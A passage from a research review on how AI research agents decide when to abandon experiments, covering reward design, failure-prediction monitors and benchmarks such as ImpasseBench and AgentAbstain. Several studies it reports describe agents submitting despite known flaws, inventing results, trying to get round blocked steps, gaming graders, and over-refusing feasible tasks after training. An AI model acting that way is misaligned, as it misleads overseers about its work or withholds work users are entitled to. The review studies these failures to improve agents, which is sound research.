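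Some of the rejected predictions led to better ideas. After two failed experiments, agents traced the problem to the program that produced the demonstrations the robot was copying. That program had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million frames. A third experiment used new demonstrations with sidestepping and braking, and raised the score from 78.7 to 91.0. The agents had dropped two hypotheses but kept working on the same question, which the vision-transformer agent struggled to do under its keep-or-revert rule.

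However, both versions of the project used cards, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the cards. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues report that an earlier system without cards drifted towards small refinements, but that system also differed in several other ways.

Agents in one of the two versions consulted a store of one researcher's preferences before choosing a direction. They tried adapting robots after training, an approach that agents without the store never tested in 34 experiments. Agents without it also repeated one another's work, and seven groups diagnosed the same faulty demonstrations before one group acted on the diagnosis. The best scores did not clearly favour either version, and a different person ran each one, so the differences may partly reflect the operators. Still, a supervisor can meet a need that a stopping rule cannot, by suggesting a neglected alternative.

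A card can also specify what happens next. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a project in which every paid experiment had a dated plan with "live/die branches", including branches for null and harmful results. A program linked each rule to the resulting verdict. The researchers would have preferred to avoid two of the verdicts, one to stop and one to refuse a launch, but they reported both.

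### Which rule suits which failure?

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the decider reads | What it may do | Effect on persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRED | A model, once a round | Best solution, log and budget | Choose the next step or stop | Either |
| Station's Supervisor | A separate agent | Proposals and progress reports | Refuse a change of direction | Longer |
| Meta Reflection | GPT-5.5, every 50 ticks | The agent's past work | Advise | Usually longer |
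| Outside judge and monitor | A separate model and a program | Summary of finished results | Reject a candidate or reopen a run | Longer |
| LLMZero's checker | A model, every 15 minutes | Score curves | End a run | Shorter |
| Experiment card | A rule the agent wrote earlier | The result | Declare a prediction false | Shorter |

The rules conflict because their designers faced different problems. LLMZero gets a score every few minutes, has a good result to compare it with, and has many other runs waiting for the same processors. Early results are informative and a mistaken stop loses only one run, so stopping quickly works well. In Station, an early failure may mean only that the agent chose a poor way to measure something, and abandoning a direction can lose every later finding that would have built on the first one. More patience makes sense there if the question is good.

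The failures in the previous section call for different remedies. The agent that watched a crashed job for eight hours needed a frequent check on progress. The vision-transformer agent needed a limit on failed attempts, like BRED's but also covering changes to settings. The Supervisor in Station could have made the plateau worse by enforcing the plan. A commitment period would have suited the personality agent, which dropped its most ambitious claim after an early test on weak data.

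A commitment rule that forced the alarm agent to spend 60 ticks on any of the approaches it hastily rejected would probably have wasted the time, because its reviewer thought those approaches didn't work. The agent would have done better with a judge that refused its negative paper and sent the agent back for new ideas. A judge with that power would also help with agents that find a serious flaw and submit anyway.

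None of these teams compared its arrangement with the others on the same task, so this matching is an inference from how the rules work. The rules can also work together at different levels. A laboratory could hold an agent to a question for a week, make it change methods after three failures in fair tests, and let a checker end bad training runs within the hour.

### A worked decision record

An agent can combine several of these ideas in a short record that it writes before starting a line of inquiry. In the arithmetic project, the agent has used three of its ten days and has 140 GPU-hours left. Sorting by digit count has failed, and according to the earlier calculation, the next thing to try is removing wrong answers from the training examples. A full training run takes 20 GPU-hours and about a day.

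| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | There is a 30% chance that cleaning the data raises the average score from 71% to 73%. |
| Fair test | Before any training, the cleaning program must find at least 45 of 50 wrong answers planted in a sample. |
| Kill criterion | Train twice. Drop the idea if the average is below 71.5%. If it is between 71.5% and 72.5%, train once more and drop the idea if the average of all three is below 72%. |
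| If it passes | Report the gain and ask the laboratory whether to adopt the cleaned data. |
| Review date | When the second training ends, or at the end of day five, whichever comes first. |
| If there is no valid score by then | Record the idea as untested and move to the alternative. |
| Spending limit | 60 GPU-hours, including any repairs. |
| Next-best alternative | Rank problems by how often a trained model gets them wrong. This needs 80 GPU-hours and has a 20% chance of success. |
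| Who applies the criterion | A script calculates the averages. A fresh copy of the model reads this record and the results, but not the agent's transcript. |
| Reason to reopen | The laboratory finds a better way to detect wrong answers. |

The scaffold locks the record when the first training run starts. Until then the agent can propose changes, and afterwards only the laboratory can make them.

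The kill criterion allows for noise, because single trainings vary by about a point. If the agent trained only twice and used 72% as its cut-off, it would drop a real two-point gain about 8% of the time and accept a useless change equally often. A third training, needed only for borderline results, reduces both error rates to between 4% and 5%. Cleaning is limited to 60 GPU-hours because using more would leave too few for the 80-hour ordering test.

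Suppose the first two trainings score 71.9% and 71.7%. Their average of 71.8% is borderline, so the agent trains again and gets 71.2%, which lowers the average to 71.6%. If cleaning adds either two points or nothing, these results reduce the chance of a two-point gain from 30% to about 4%. The fresh copy applies the criterion and drops the idea. An agent reading its own transcript might see a trend and try again, because all three scores are above the old average. The agent saves the cleaning program and the three scores, then starts the ordering test with the 80 GPU-hours it needs.

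## How could an agent be trained to quit at the right time?

Training could make an agent better at deciding when to stop, rather than constraining it from outside as a decision record does. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the most reward. What it learns about quitting depends on the rewards for success, failure and stopping early.

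### Rewards for success, effort and quitting

Many training tasks give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. If effort carries no penalty, an agent can never gain by quitting, because continuing with a 1% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.01 and quitting has a reward of 0.

Penalizing each step gives the agent a reason to stop. In the earlier example, a line of inquiry is equally likely to be good or hopeless, and each experiment on a good line has a one-in-five chance of success. If success adds 1 to the reward and each experiment subtracts 0.05, the agent should quit after five failures, as before.

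The designer could also add a reward s for quitting. The agent can still collect it after another failure, so it gives up s only if the next experiment succeeds. That experiment is therefore worth pq(1 − s), and the agent should quit once p falls below

0.05 / (0.2 × (1 − s)) = 0.25 / (1 − s)

| Reward for quitting | Quit when p is below | Failures before quitting | Chance that the project succeeds |
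|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 4 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 3 | 24% |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0 | 0% |

With a reward of 0.6 for quitting, the agent quits without running a single experiment. That would be right if the laboratory could pass the problem to a stronger model and expect a benefit of 0.6. But if the only benefit of quitting is the compute it saves, the reward for quitting should be zero, because the penalty for each experiment already accounts for that saving and a positive reward would count it twice.

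A reward for quitting cannot replace a penalty for effort. If experiments carry no penalty and the agent can always collect the reward later, it loses nothing by running another experiment.

### When the right reward is not enough

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tried to train two Qwen3 models to admit when they could not solve a problem. The training task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer with probability P of being right then has an expected reward of P − (1 − P), so the model should refuse whenever P is below 50%.

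The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, instead learned to refuse less often, with refusals falling from 14% of problems to under 1%. Raising the reward for a refusal to 0.5, which moves the break-even point to 75%, made almost no difference. The same reward of 0 worked much better on the 14-billion-parameter model, which refused 25% of problems and also became more accurate.

Guan and colleagues argue that models refuse too rarely for training to reinforce refusal. This may be only part of the explanation, since the smaller model refused one problem in seven before training. Their remedy, CaRL, creates examples of refusal from failed attempts. It keeps the model's reasoning, replaces the wrong answer with a refusal and a summary of what the model tried, and gives this version a reward of 0. The model can then learn from both endings to the same attempt, with the refusal scoring higher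 than the wrong answer.

Before training, the smaller model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing in 65.5% of its failures. Training with CaRL reduced this to 7% and left accuracy about the same. On Sudoku, which was not in the training data, the rate fell from 89% to 43%. But the larger model lost six percentage points of accuracy on Sudoku, so it probably began refusing some puzzles it could have solved. A simpler method, which trained the models to imitate a fixed set of correct answers and refusals, did far worse. Both models then refused over 90% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

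CaRL did more to teach the smaller model to admit failure than to recognise it early. On the hardest Countdown problems, its responses were only about 13% shorter than those of the model trained with the reward alone. The method also treats every failed attempt as a case where refusing would have been right. In research, where a first failure may only be due to a bug, this training could make an agent give up when it should be checking its code.

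### Stopping when the value estimate is too low

*Knowing When to Quit* by Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), a different paper with the same main title, derives a rule for stopping in the middle of an answer. The model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a fixed reward r for stopping without an answer. The reward r represents the benefit of passing the question to a person or a better model. There is no penalty for effort, but stopping can still be the better choice because a model that finishes with a wrong answer gets 0 instead of r.

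The rule uses a value estimate, V, which predicts the reward still to be expected if the model continues. With these rewards, V is simply the probability that the final answer will be right. Suppose the model stops at this point with probability a. Its expected reward is

a × r + (1 − a) × V

This is linear in a, so the best value of a is always at one end of its range. The model should stop if V is below r and continue otherwise. A full calculation of V would also include the value of being able to stop later, but that value depends on the stopping rule, which in turn depends on V. Davidov and colleagues avoid this circularity by calculating V for a model that always continues to the end.

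The rule provably never does worse on average than answering every question, provided V is known exactly. It does strictly better if the model can reach a point where V is below r. The rule is also at least as good as applying the same threshold once, before the model starts writing. But a single check later in the answer can do better than the rule if some answers look bad early and then recover.

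The proof that no other stopping rule could do better requires much stronger assumptions. The underlying model must already be the best possible, and the reward must not include the usual penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. The proof also concerns a model that receives no outside input while writing text, so a perfect model would learn nothing by waiting.

A research agent does learn by waiting, so it would need to add the option value of further experiments to V. Suppose success is worth 1, quitting is worth 0.5, and a line has a 40% chance of success. The agent would stop under the rule. But if a free test could show whether the line will succeed, the agent could run it and quit only if the result was negative, for an expected value of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

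The team estimated V with a probe, a small network that reads the model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally as it writes). They let the model finish many answers, marked each one right or wrong, and trained the probe to predict that mark from every earlier point in the answer. The probe has roughly 10,000 parameters, compared with billions in the model, so running it at every token adds very little compute.

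The next table shows results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, when each method declined to answer 90% of them.

| Model | Accuracy answering everything | Accuracy on answered problems: best baseline | Accuracy on answered problems: value threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 43% | 75% | 91% |

The probe is clearly better at identifying promising attempts than the baselines, which decide from the question alone or at one fixed point. But stopping this often loses most of the correct answers. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would get 16 right by answering them all and 6.4 right by answering only ten, so stopping is worthwhile only if r is above about 0.11. Qwen would go from 43 right answers to nine, so r would have to be above about 0.38. A laboratory where one discovery makes up for many failures should set a much lower threshold.

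### Can agents forecast their own failure?

Many laboratories use models through an interface that hides their internal states, so they can't train a probe. They can still ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such forecasts from five models on four kinds of task: fixing software, answering questions by searching, solving Sokoban puzzles, and managing a simulated warehouse.

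The team recorded complete runs with no budget limit. It then replayed each run to the same model, one turn at a time, and asked for a forecast. The model could give a range for the tokens, money or other resources it still needed, or declare the task impossible within the budget. Since the forecasts came after the run, they could not affect it.

The models were too optimistic. In failing runs, they still rated the task feasible over 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. Success rates correlated only weakly, at about 0.35, with the quality of feasibility forecasts.

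Even so, the forecasts were good enough to save resources. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped the first time the model predicted that success was impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms per check in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
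| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

The policy would have lowered overall success by only 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are surprisingly large given how late the models detected failure, probably in part because the first alarm ends the run, even if the model would have classified the task as feasible again a turn later. The savings were largest on the warehouse and software tasks and close to zero on search questions, where most runs ended before any alarm.

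Training improved some forecasts much more than others. On Sokoban, a small Qwen model judged feasibility correctly 25.5% of the time before training and about 90% after training on labelled examples. Its estimated ranges for the resources it still needed contained the true figure 10.5% of the time before training, and 47% after labelled examples followed by reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning alone, the model either called everything impossible or produced invalid answers. Trained models kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score when tested on a different task, so a forecaster trained on puzzles would probably be of little use in a laboratory.

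Open-ended work may be harder to forecast than any of these tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of agents that research questions online, finds that signs of uncertainty in the middle of a run do not predict whether it will fail. The agents often abandoned one search direction for another, so low confidence in the current direction was a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be wrong. The study therefore recommends letting the agent finish and retrying if its confidence is low at the end. A research agent should likewise estimate the current line of inquiry's chance of success separately from the project's. It has reason to switch lines if the current one is unlikely to succeed, but reason to quit only if the whole project is.

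Two other papers forecast the outcome of the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses that outcome as the training target because a "correct" step is hard to define when a long task can have many valid next steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asks models to estimate the chance that an agent built on the same model will succeed, and finds them overconfident.

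### Training a separate model to predict failure

A second model could monitor the agent instead. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to predict, from a coding agent's last three actions and their results, whether the run would fail. The training data came from 4,867 tasks with automatic tests, which labelled each finished run as a success or failure. The system checks each new run after the fifth tool call and every third call after that, and ends the run if the predicted risk of failure crosses a threshold. For runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the team set the threshold so that it stopped at most 5% of successful runs in a calibration sample.

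| Benchmark | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 5.0% | 1.0% | −4.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 43.5% | 27.8% | −24.2% |

The monitor was about equally good at telling failing runs from successful ones on the two benchmarks, yet the same threshold stopped far more good runs on the second. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs may be part of the reason, because each extra check could raise a false alarm. This would matter for long research projects. If each check had an independent 1% chance of stopping a good project, 100 checks would stop it by mistake 63% of the time.

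*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the thresholds for all checks together. The user chooses what share of successful runs must survive every check, and the system divides the permitted losses among the checks. With a target of 90%, this saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much compute as the best single check. The guarantee that the chosen share will survive depends on new tasks resembling the ones used to set the thresholds.

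Cost per solved task can also be the wrong measure. Liang and colleagues show that a monitor lowers this cost if

g > m + r

where g is the share of compute saved by stopping, m is the monitor's own cost as a share of the original compute, and r is the share of successes lost. This treats a lost success as if the laboratory could replace it at the average cost. If a success is worth v times its average cost, the condition for a net benefit becomes g > m + vr. On SWE-bench Pro, g − m was about 0.45 and r about 0.28, so the monitor was worthwhile only if v was below about 1.6. Research successes are often worth far more than that, and a monitor that makes each one cheaper could still leave the laboratory worse off.

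A more accurate monitor is not always a better investment either. On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 predicted failure best, but its checks cost 45% as much as the runs themselves and saved only 16%. Expensive judges may be more worthwhile in research than in coding, because GPU time can cost much more than reading a log. The checker Fang and colleagues used to end training runs was a prompted language model with no special training.

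An agent that predicts failure also needs to know the cause, because it should drop a question that is too hard but restart if this attempt took a bad turn. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how well monitors distinguish successful from failed runs by the same model on the same task. A monitor that only recognises hard tasks would do no better than chance in this comparison. The paper also describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that learns partly from such pairs of runs and restarts unpromising ones. When set to wrongly flag 5% of good runs, it uses 15% to 20% fewer tokens.

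*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) also compares runs of the same task. Its predictor, Precog-RM, converts each run's actions and results into a point in a learned space, then checks whether a new run lies closer to the average of past successes or of past failures on that task. Given four examples of each, it usually separates successes from failures well, even on new tasks. A research agent working on an unsolved question has no past successes to supply, and the study excluded tasks on which every run failed.

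They also used the predictor during reinforcement learning. When its confidence in a prediction was high, the system ended the run and used the predicted outcome as the reward. This cut training compute by up to 47.3% with little change in the agent's success rate. In research, the same shortcut could reinforce the predictor's mistakes. If it wrongly predicted that an unusual method would fail, the run would end and training would penalise the method before anyone saw the actual result.

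### Learned policies for stopping

Two October 2026 papers describe policies that control how long a model thinks. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies*, Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues (2026) train a probe called BELT to predict whether the model's current answer is right, whether its final answer will be right, whether any later answer will be right, and whether the current answer will match the final one. They then fit a simple policy that uses these predictions to choose when to stop, given a set penalty per token. On five sets of mathematics problems, this cut token use by 41% for one model and 51% for another without lowering accuracy.

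Separating predictions from the value of compute would be useful in research. In the arithmetic project, a GPU-hour is worth more when the agent has a promising alternative, but the alternative doesn't change the chance that the current idea works. The agent could therefore keep its predictions and recalculate only the stopping point.

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) presents a policy that decides when an agent has thought enough to act. In an online shopping task, the policy cut reasoning tokens by 42% with about the same success rate. Oh and Lee trained it by checking whether stopping early led to the same action as the agent's full reasoning. If the full reasoning would have led the agent to continue a hopeless search, this training would teach it to make the same bad decision with less reasoning.

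Neither policy decides whether to abandon a project. An orchestrator, a model that divides work among other agents and combines their results, often makes that decision. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed 84 papers and systems up to May 2026 and found methods for training an orchestrator to create agents, assign work, communicate and combine results, but none for training it to decide when to stop. The systems stopped when an outside check confirmed the answer or after a fixed number of steps.

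Zhang suggests adding a stop action to the orchestrator and training it with a reward that subtracts a penalty for each step. But this training also requires knowing what another step would have achieved, which nobody observes after the orchestrator stops. Other work may exist, since the collection was not meant to be exhaustive.

### Why research is harder to learn from

Most of these methods need thousands of finished attempts. Running 4,867 projects the size of the arithmetic one, at 200 GPU-hours each, would take almost a million GPU-hours. Smaller decisions are much easier to learn. The nanoGPT speedrun alone produced about 10,000 short training runs in May. A laboratory could use such records to train an agent to recognise a bad training run, but the records contain far fewer examples of an agent abandoning a whole approach.

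Research also lacks a quick and reliable label for success. A coding agent's tests pass or fail within minutes, whereas AstraZeneca's decision to drop olaparib in 2011 might have been labeled a good stop until the drug later succeeded. Experts may disagree even when they have all the data, as the reviewers of aducanumab did. A laboratory could have another model grade the work, but the agent might learn to earn higher grades without doing better research.

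A third difficulty is that when an agent abandons a line that would have worked, the record contains no success, so the decision looks correct. StopLoss and BAGEN avoided this by letting every run finish and then calculating where a policy would have stopped it. To detect such mistakes in real projects, a laboratory would have to continue a random sample of the ones it would otherwise stop.

Suppose a laboratory continues ten of the 100 lines its agent wants to drop, and one succeeds. The best estimate is that 10% of the lines the agent wants to drop would succeed if continued, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%. At 80 GPU-hours per line, this rough estimate would take 800 GPU-hours. The laboratory could learn with less compute by first testing the agent's decisions about short experiments.

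Training also has to reward useful negative results. If they earn nothing, an agent has a reason to hide them or to keep going until something looks positive. But if every negative result earns a fixed reward, the agent can collect it by testing ideas that are sure to fail.

One solution is to reward a negative result for the work it saves others. The ordering test in the arithmetic project takes 80 GPU-hours and would save 600 if it succeeded, so it is worth running only if its chance of success is above 13%. Suppose another agent believes the chance is 20% and plans to run it. A careful negative result that lowers the chance to 5% would prevent an expected loss of 80 − 0.05 × 600 = 50 GPU-hours. A weak result that lowers it only to 15% would save nothing, because the test would still be worth running. Disproving an idea that nobody would have tried would also earn no reward. The laboratory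 would have to estimate these probabilities itself, since an agent that supplied them could inflate its own reward.

### Should training tolerate early failure?

Manso's economic model in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) offers some guidance on the timing of rewards. An employee works for two periods and can shirk, use a known method or try a new one with an uncertain chance of success. Manso proves that ordinary pay for performance works well if the employer wants the employee to use the known method. If the employer wants the employee to try the new one, the best contract tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays for success later.

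A simplified version shows why. Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, and the new one has a 35% chance of always succeeding and a 65% chance of never succeeding. An agent that tries the new method in the first round keeps it if it works and returns to the known method if it fails. The table shows the agent's expected reward when each success it is credited with is worth 1.

| Reward scheme | Try the new method first | Use the known method throughout |
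|---|---|---|
| Every success counts | 1.025 | 1.000 |
| A failure in the first round ends the run | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Only success in the second round counts | 0.675 | 0.500 |

Over two rounds, trying the new method first produces slightly more successes than starting with the known one. But if an early failure ends the run, the known method is the better choice, so training with that rule would teach agents to avoid uncertain ideas. Rewarding only the later result makes the new method clearly more attractive.

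In the example, trying the new method is worthwhile only because the agent can drop it after one failure. An agent that had to use it in both rounds would expect only 0.7 successes.

This argument applies to any agent that chooses the highest expected reward, so it doesn't matter that a model has no salary or career. Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Manso's employee understands the contract and plans around it, whereas a model in training becomes more likely to repeat whatever happened to score well. It may need to train on many projects before it learns that an early failure can lead to a later success. Manso's contract also has to prevent the employee from shirking. A model has no taste for leisure, but a penalty for each step can have a similar effect, because giving up without a serious attempt can then score higher than trying.

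A reasonable design would score the agent on everything it achieves with a whole budget, deduct points for the compute it uses, and add no penalty for individual experiments that fail. The agent would then need no special reward for quitting a weak line of inquiry, because it could score higher by using the remaining compute on a better one.

The drawback is that a ten-day project would produce only one score, which gives little indication of which decisions, among the agent's many, were good. A laboratory could reduce this problem by training the agent on short experiments first and using whole projects only to train its decisions about which line to pursue. None of the training methods described here has been used this way on research projects, so it is still unknown whether tolerance for early failure improves agents' research.

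## How can the timing of quitting be tested?

To test whether a training method or rule improves an agent's timing, a laboratory has to know which of the agent's decisions to quit were right. This is hard mainly because, as in training, nobody sees what a dropped line of inquiry would have yielded.

Measures that rely on the agent's own record can therefore miss premature abandonment. *DeepRewind* (2026), for example, describes a system for agents that research questions online. The system counts a conclusion as premature if later evidence from the same run contradicts it. This works when the agent accepts an idea and keeps investigating it. But an agent that wrongly rejects an idea usually stops collecting evidence about it, so the run doesn't contain the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

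### Finding out what a dropped line was worth

The simplest test uses tasks whose answers the examiner already knows. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents puzzle games in which a legal move can make the board unsolvable without warning. A computer search can prove that a board is lost, so the examiner knows for certain when a player should start again. In one game, agents reached a proven dead end in 173 of 439 attempts. They mostly mistook the rejected moves for missed clicks. Perfect timing would be too strict a standard, because even a person who solved every puzzle made a median of five moves on lost boards in another game before undoing them or restarting.

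Research rarely offers such proofs. Known answers usually come from successful papers, so tests based on them favour persistence, as Station's rediscovery tasks do. A test can also favour stopping. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent reads the logs of five failed attempts to tune a text classifier and recommends whether to continue. The right answer is to stop, so an agent that always recommends stopping would get it right.

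Matched pairs of tasks prevent an agent from passing by always quitting or never quitting. The examiner takes a solvable task and creates a second version with one change that rules out success. The agent has to complete the first and abandon the second. The drawback is that the examiner must be certain the change makes success impossible, which is easy to arrange with a missing file or a contradictory instruction but much harder with a false hypothesis.

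When nobody knows the right time to quit, researchers can rewind a run and compare the alternatives. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' runs in a simulated household up to chosen points, then tried three options from each point: letting the agent carry on, handing over to an expert, and quitting. They could then calculate regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option. Among states with a predicted risk of failure above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. An agent that correctly forecasts failure may therefore still choose the wrong response, so a test has to score the decision as well as the forecast.

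*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that train small language models. In 1,338 recorded runs, agents changed their training strategy between consecutive trainings only 2.1% of the time. For one run on each of three benchmarks, the researchers made a copy partway through and told it to switch to a particular alternative strategy. With the same remaining budget, the copy beat the original on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.44 percentage points. Because the researchers chose both when to switch and which strategy to switch to, this shows that a better strategy was available, but not that agents should usually switch.

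In other runs, an advisory model proposed 21 changes of strategy and the agent adopted none, although it adopted all 22 proposals for improving its existing strategy. When the researchers told the agent in the copied runs only to reconsider, without naming an alternative, it kept its strategy every time.

A single continuation can also succeed or fail by luck. In *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026), two models continued reasoning from points where their current answer was wrong. One continuation recovered 26.6% of the time for one model and 18.9% for the other. With four continuations from each point, at least one recovered in 35.7% and 26.0% of cases. If every point had offered the same chance of recovery, those figures would have been about 71% and 57%. So the models probably could not recover from most of these points, but recovered from the rest about three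 times in four. One continuation would usually have been enough to distinguish recoverable points from unrecoverable ones. A good research idea may succeed much less reliably, in which case the laboratory would need several continuations.

In real projects, the laboratory has to continue a random sample of the dropped lines. It can save compute by sampling borderline decisions more heavily and weighting the results. For example, if it continues half of the borderline lines and a tenth of those the agent considered hopeless, each success counts as two dropped good lines in the borderline group and ten in the hopeless group. A fresh copy of the agent should continue the sampled lines, because the original may repeat its old pattern.

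Even then, the result shows only whether this agent could have made the line of inquiry work. The results of ResearchGym's agents, for example, would have made five sound ideas look hopeless.

Experts can judge a decision without extra compute, as the original authors did when they graded the shadow evaluations. But they don't know what an abandoned line of inquiry would have yielded. Their ratings are most useful for projects that are too large to continue after the agent quits, and a laboratory can check the ratings against the results of smaller projects that it does continue.

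### ImpasseBench: when has an agent seen enough?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, developed ImpasseBench, which identifies the step at which an agent has enough evidence to stop. They began with 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and introduced twelve kinds of fault, one at a time. Six require outside help, for example because the agent has no permission to edit the source code. Three stop the agent from running the tests but still allow a useful fix, and two clear up if the agent tries again. In the last, the reported bug doesn't exist.

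For each lasting fault, the team wrote down what an agent must see before it has enough evidence to hand the task back. If the source code is locked, for example, the agent must have an edit refused and then either see who owns the file or have a change of permissions refused. A program then finds the step at which each run meets this standard. Handing the task back before that step is premature, and continuing long after it, when only outside help can solve the problem, is over-persistence.

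Eight models produced 19,371 trajectories of up to 80 steps each. In runs that needed outside help, agents gathered enough evidence 98.6% of the time, after an average of about 7.5 steps. Yet 33.5% of the runs used up the budget.

The team also ran every task with an extra tool for handing the work back to a person, plus instructions on when to use it. The next table covers the 4,271 pairs of runs in which the agent gathered enough evidence both with and without the tool.

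| After enough evidence that the agent needed help | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used up the budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an undesired attempt to get round the problem | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Even without the tool, agents could end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified, so they didn't persist simply because they had no way out. Giving them an explicit way to hand the task back, and permission to use it, made a large difference. The comparison can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the instructions.

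The effect also depended on the model. The share of runs that used up the budget fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra had never used it up. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed back only 19.7% of the tasks that needed help. On a separate set of tasks, the team gave this model automatic reminders when the evidence was complete, and fixed the fault whenever it asked for help properly. The reminders raised its rate of completed repairs from 7.6% to 21.8%, so stopping to ask for help can help a model finish a task.

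The tool occasionally led agents to quit too early. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed back a task even though the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. A test with only permanent faults would not have revealed this. An agent that hands back a task also needs to write a useful report. Another model judged 74.1% of the reports sufficient for someone to act on, and nearly all the others were vague about what the agent had already done.

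### Why a doubtful idea is harder to judge

In a blocked coding task, a few observations are enough to show that the agent can't complete the task, and a fault such as a locked file blocks it regardless of how valuable the fix would be. The designers also know that the task is solvable without the fault, because they started from a working fix. A research idea usually has no single step at which the evidence becomes sufficient, because the right stopping point depends on the starting odds, the payoff and the alternatives.

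An experiment may fail because the test is faulty rather than because the idea is bad. ImpasseBench is therefore strong evidence that coding agents can fail to act on a clear obstacle, but much weaker evidence about how they would respond to three experiments that show no improvement.

### Tests that punish both errors

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of everyday office and online tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one version of the task and, for the other, decline or ask for clarification. The versions differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or two records that contradict each other. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

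On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should decline. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but the two behaved very differently.

| Model | Right to act and acted | Right to decline and declined | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

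A laboratory worried about wasted compute might prefer Opus, while one worried about lost discoveries might prefer Gemini. The scores are only a rough guide to how either model would treat a long project, because each model attempted each task only once and most of the obstacles were visible before the agent started work.

Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, test whether an agent recognizes that a task is impossible, acts on that, and keeps to a sound judgment when someone challenges it. They made impossible versions of command-line and customer-service tasks and kept the originals for comparison. An agent based on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 impossible command-line tasks but handled only 26 correctly, which required stopping, giving the right reason and not inventing a result.

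The agent also had to make the decision itself. In one version of the experiment, the scaffold recorded the task as abandoned on the agent's behalf, so a simpler scoring rule would have credited the agent with 53 correct decisions it hadn't made.

The researchers then searched automatically for better scaffolds. When the search rewarded only correct refusals, the score on the command-line tasks used in the search rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. But on new tasks, a customer-service scaffold found in the same way correctly refused eight of 32 impossible tasks, no more than before, and its success on possible ones fell from 59.4% to 28.1%. When the search also rewarded solving possible tasks, the resulting scaffold still solved 59.4% of them. Training an agent to quit could easily make it less successful on feasible projects too if the test contained only hopeless ones.

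The researchers tested whether judgments hold by asking the agent once, in neutral terms, to reconsider. On customer-service tasks, it corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgments and dropped only 2.5% of its right ones. The hardest obstacles were those that agents discovered only while working, which are also the closest to a research idea that fails in the laboratory. On new customer-service tasks, all three scaffolds failed all 11 such cases.

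### Did the evidence make the agent stop?

An agent can stop at a good time for a bad reason, such as always stopping after eight steps. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a search tool that sometimes stopped returning useful results. The tool recovered in some runs and never did in others, so neither quitting immediately nor continuing indefinitely was a good policy.

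At the same step, they compared runs in which every result so far had been useless with runs in which an earlier result had been useful:

Δ = P(stop | every result useless) − P(stop | latest result useless, an earlier one useful)

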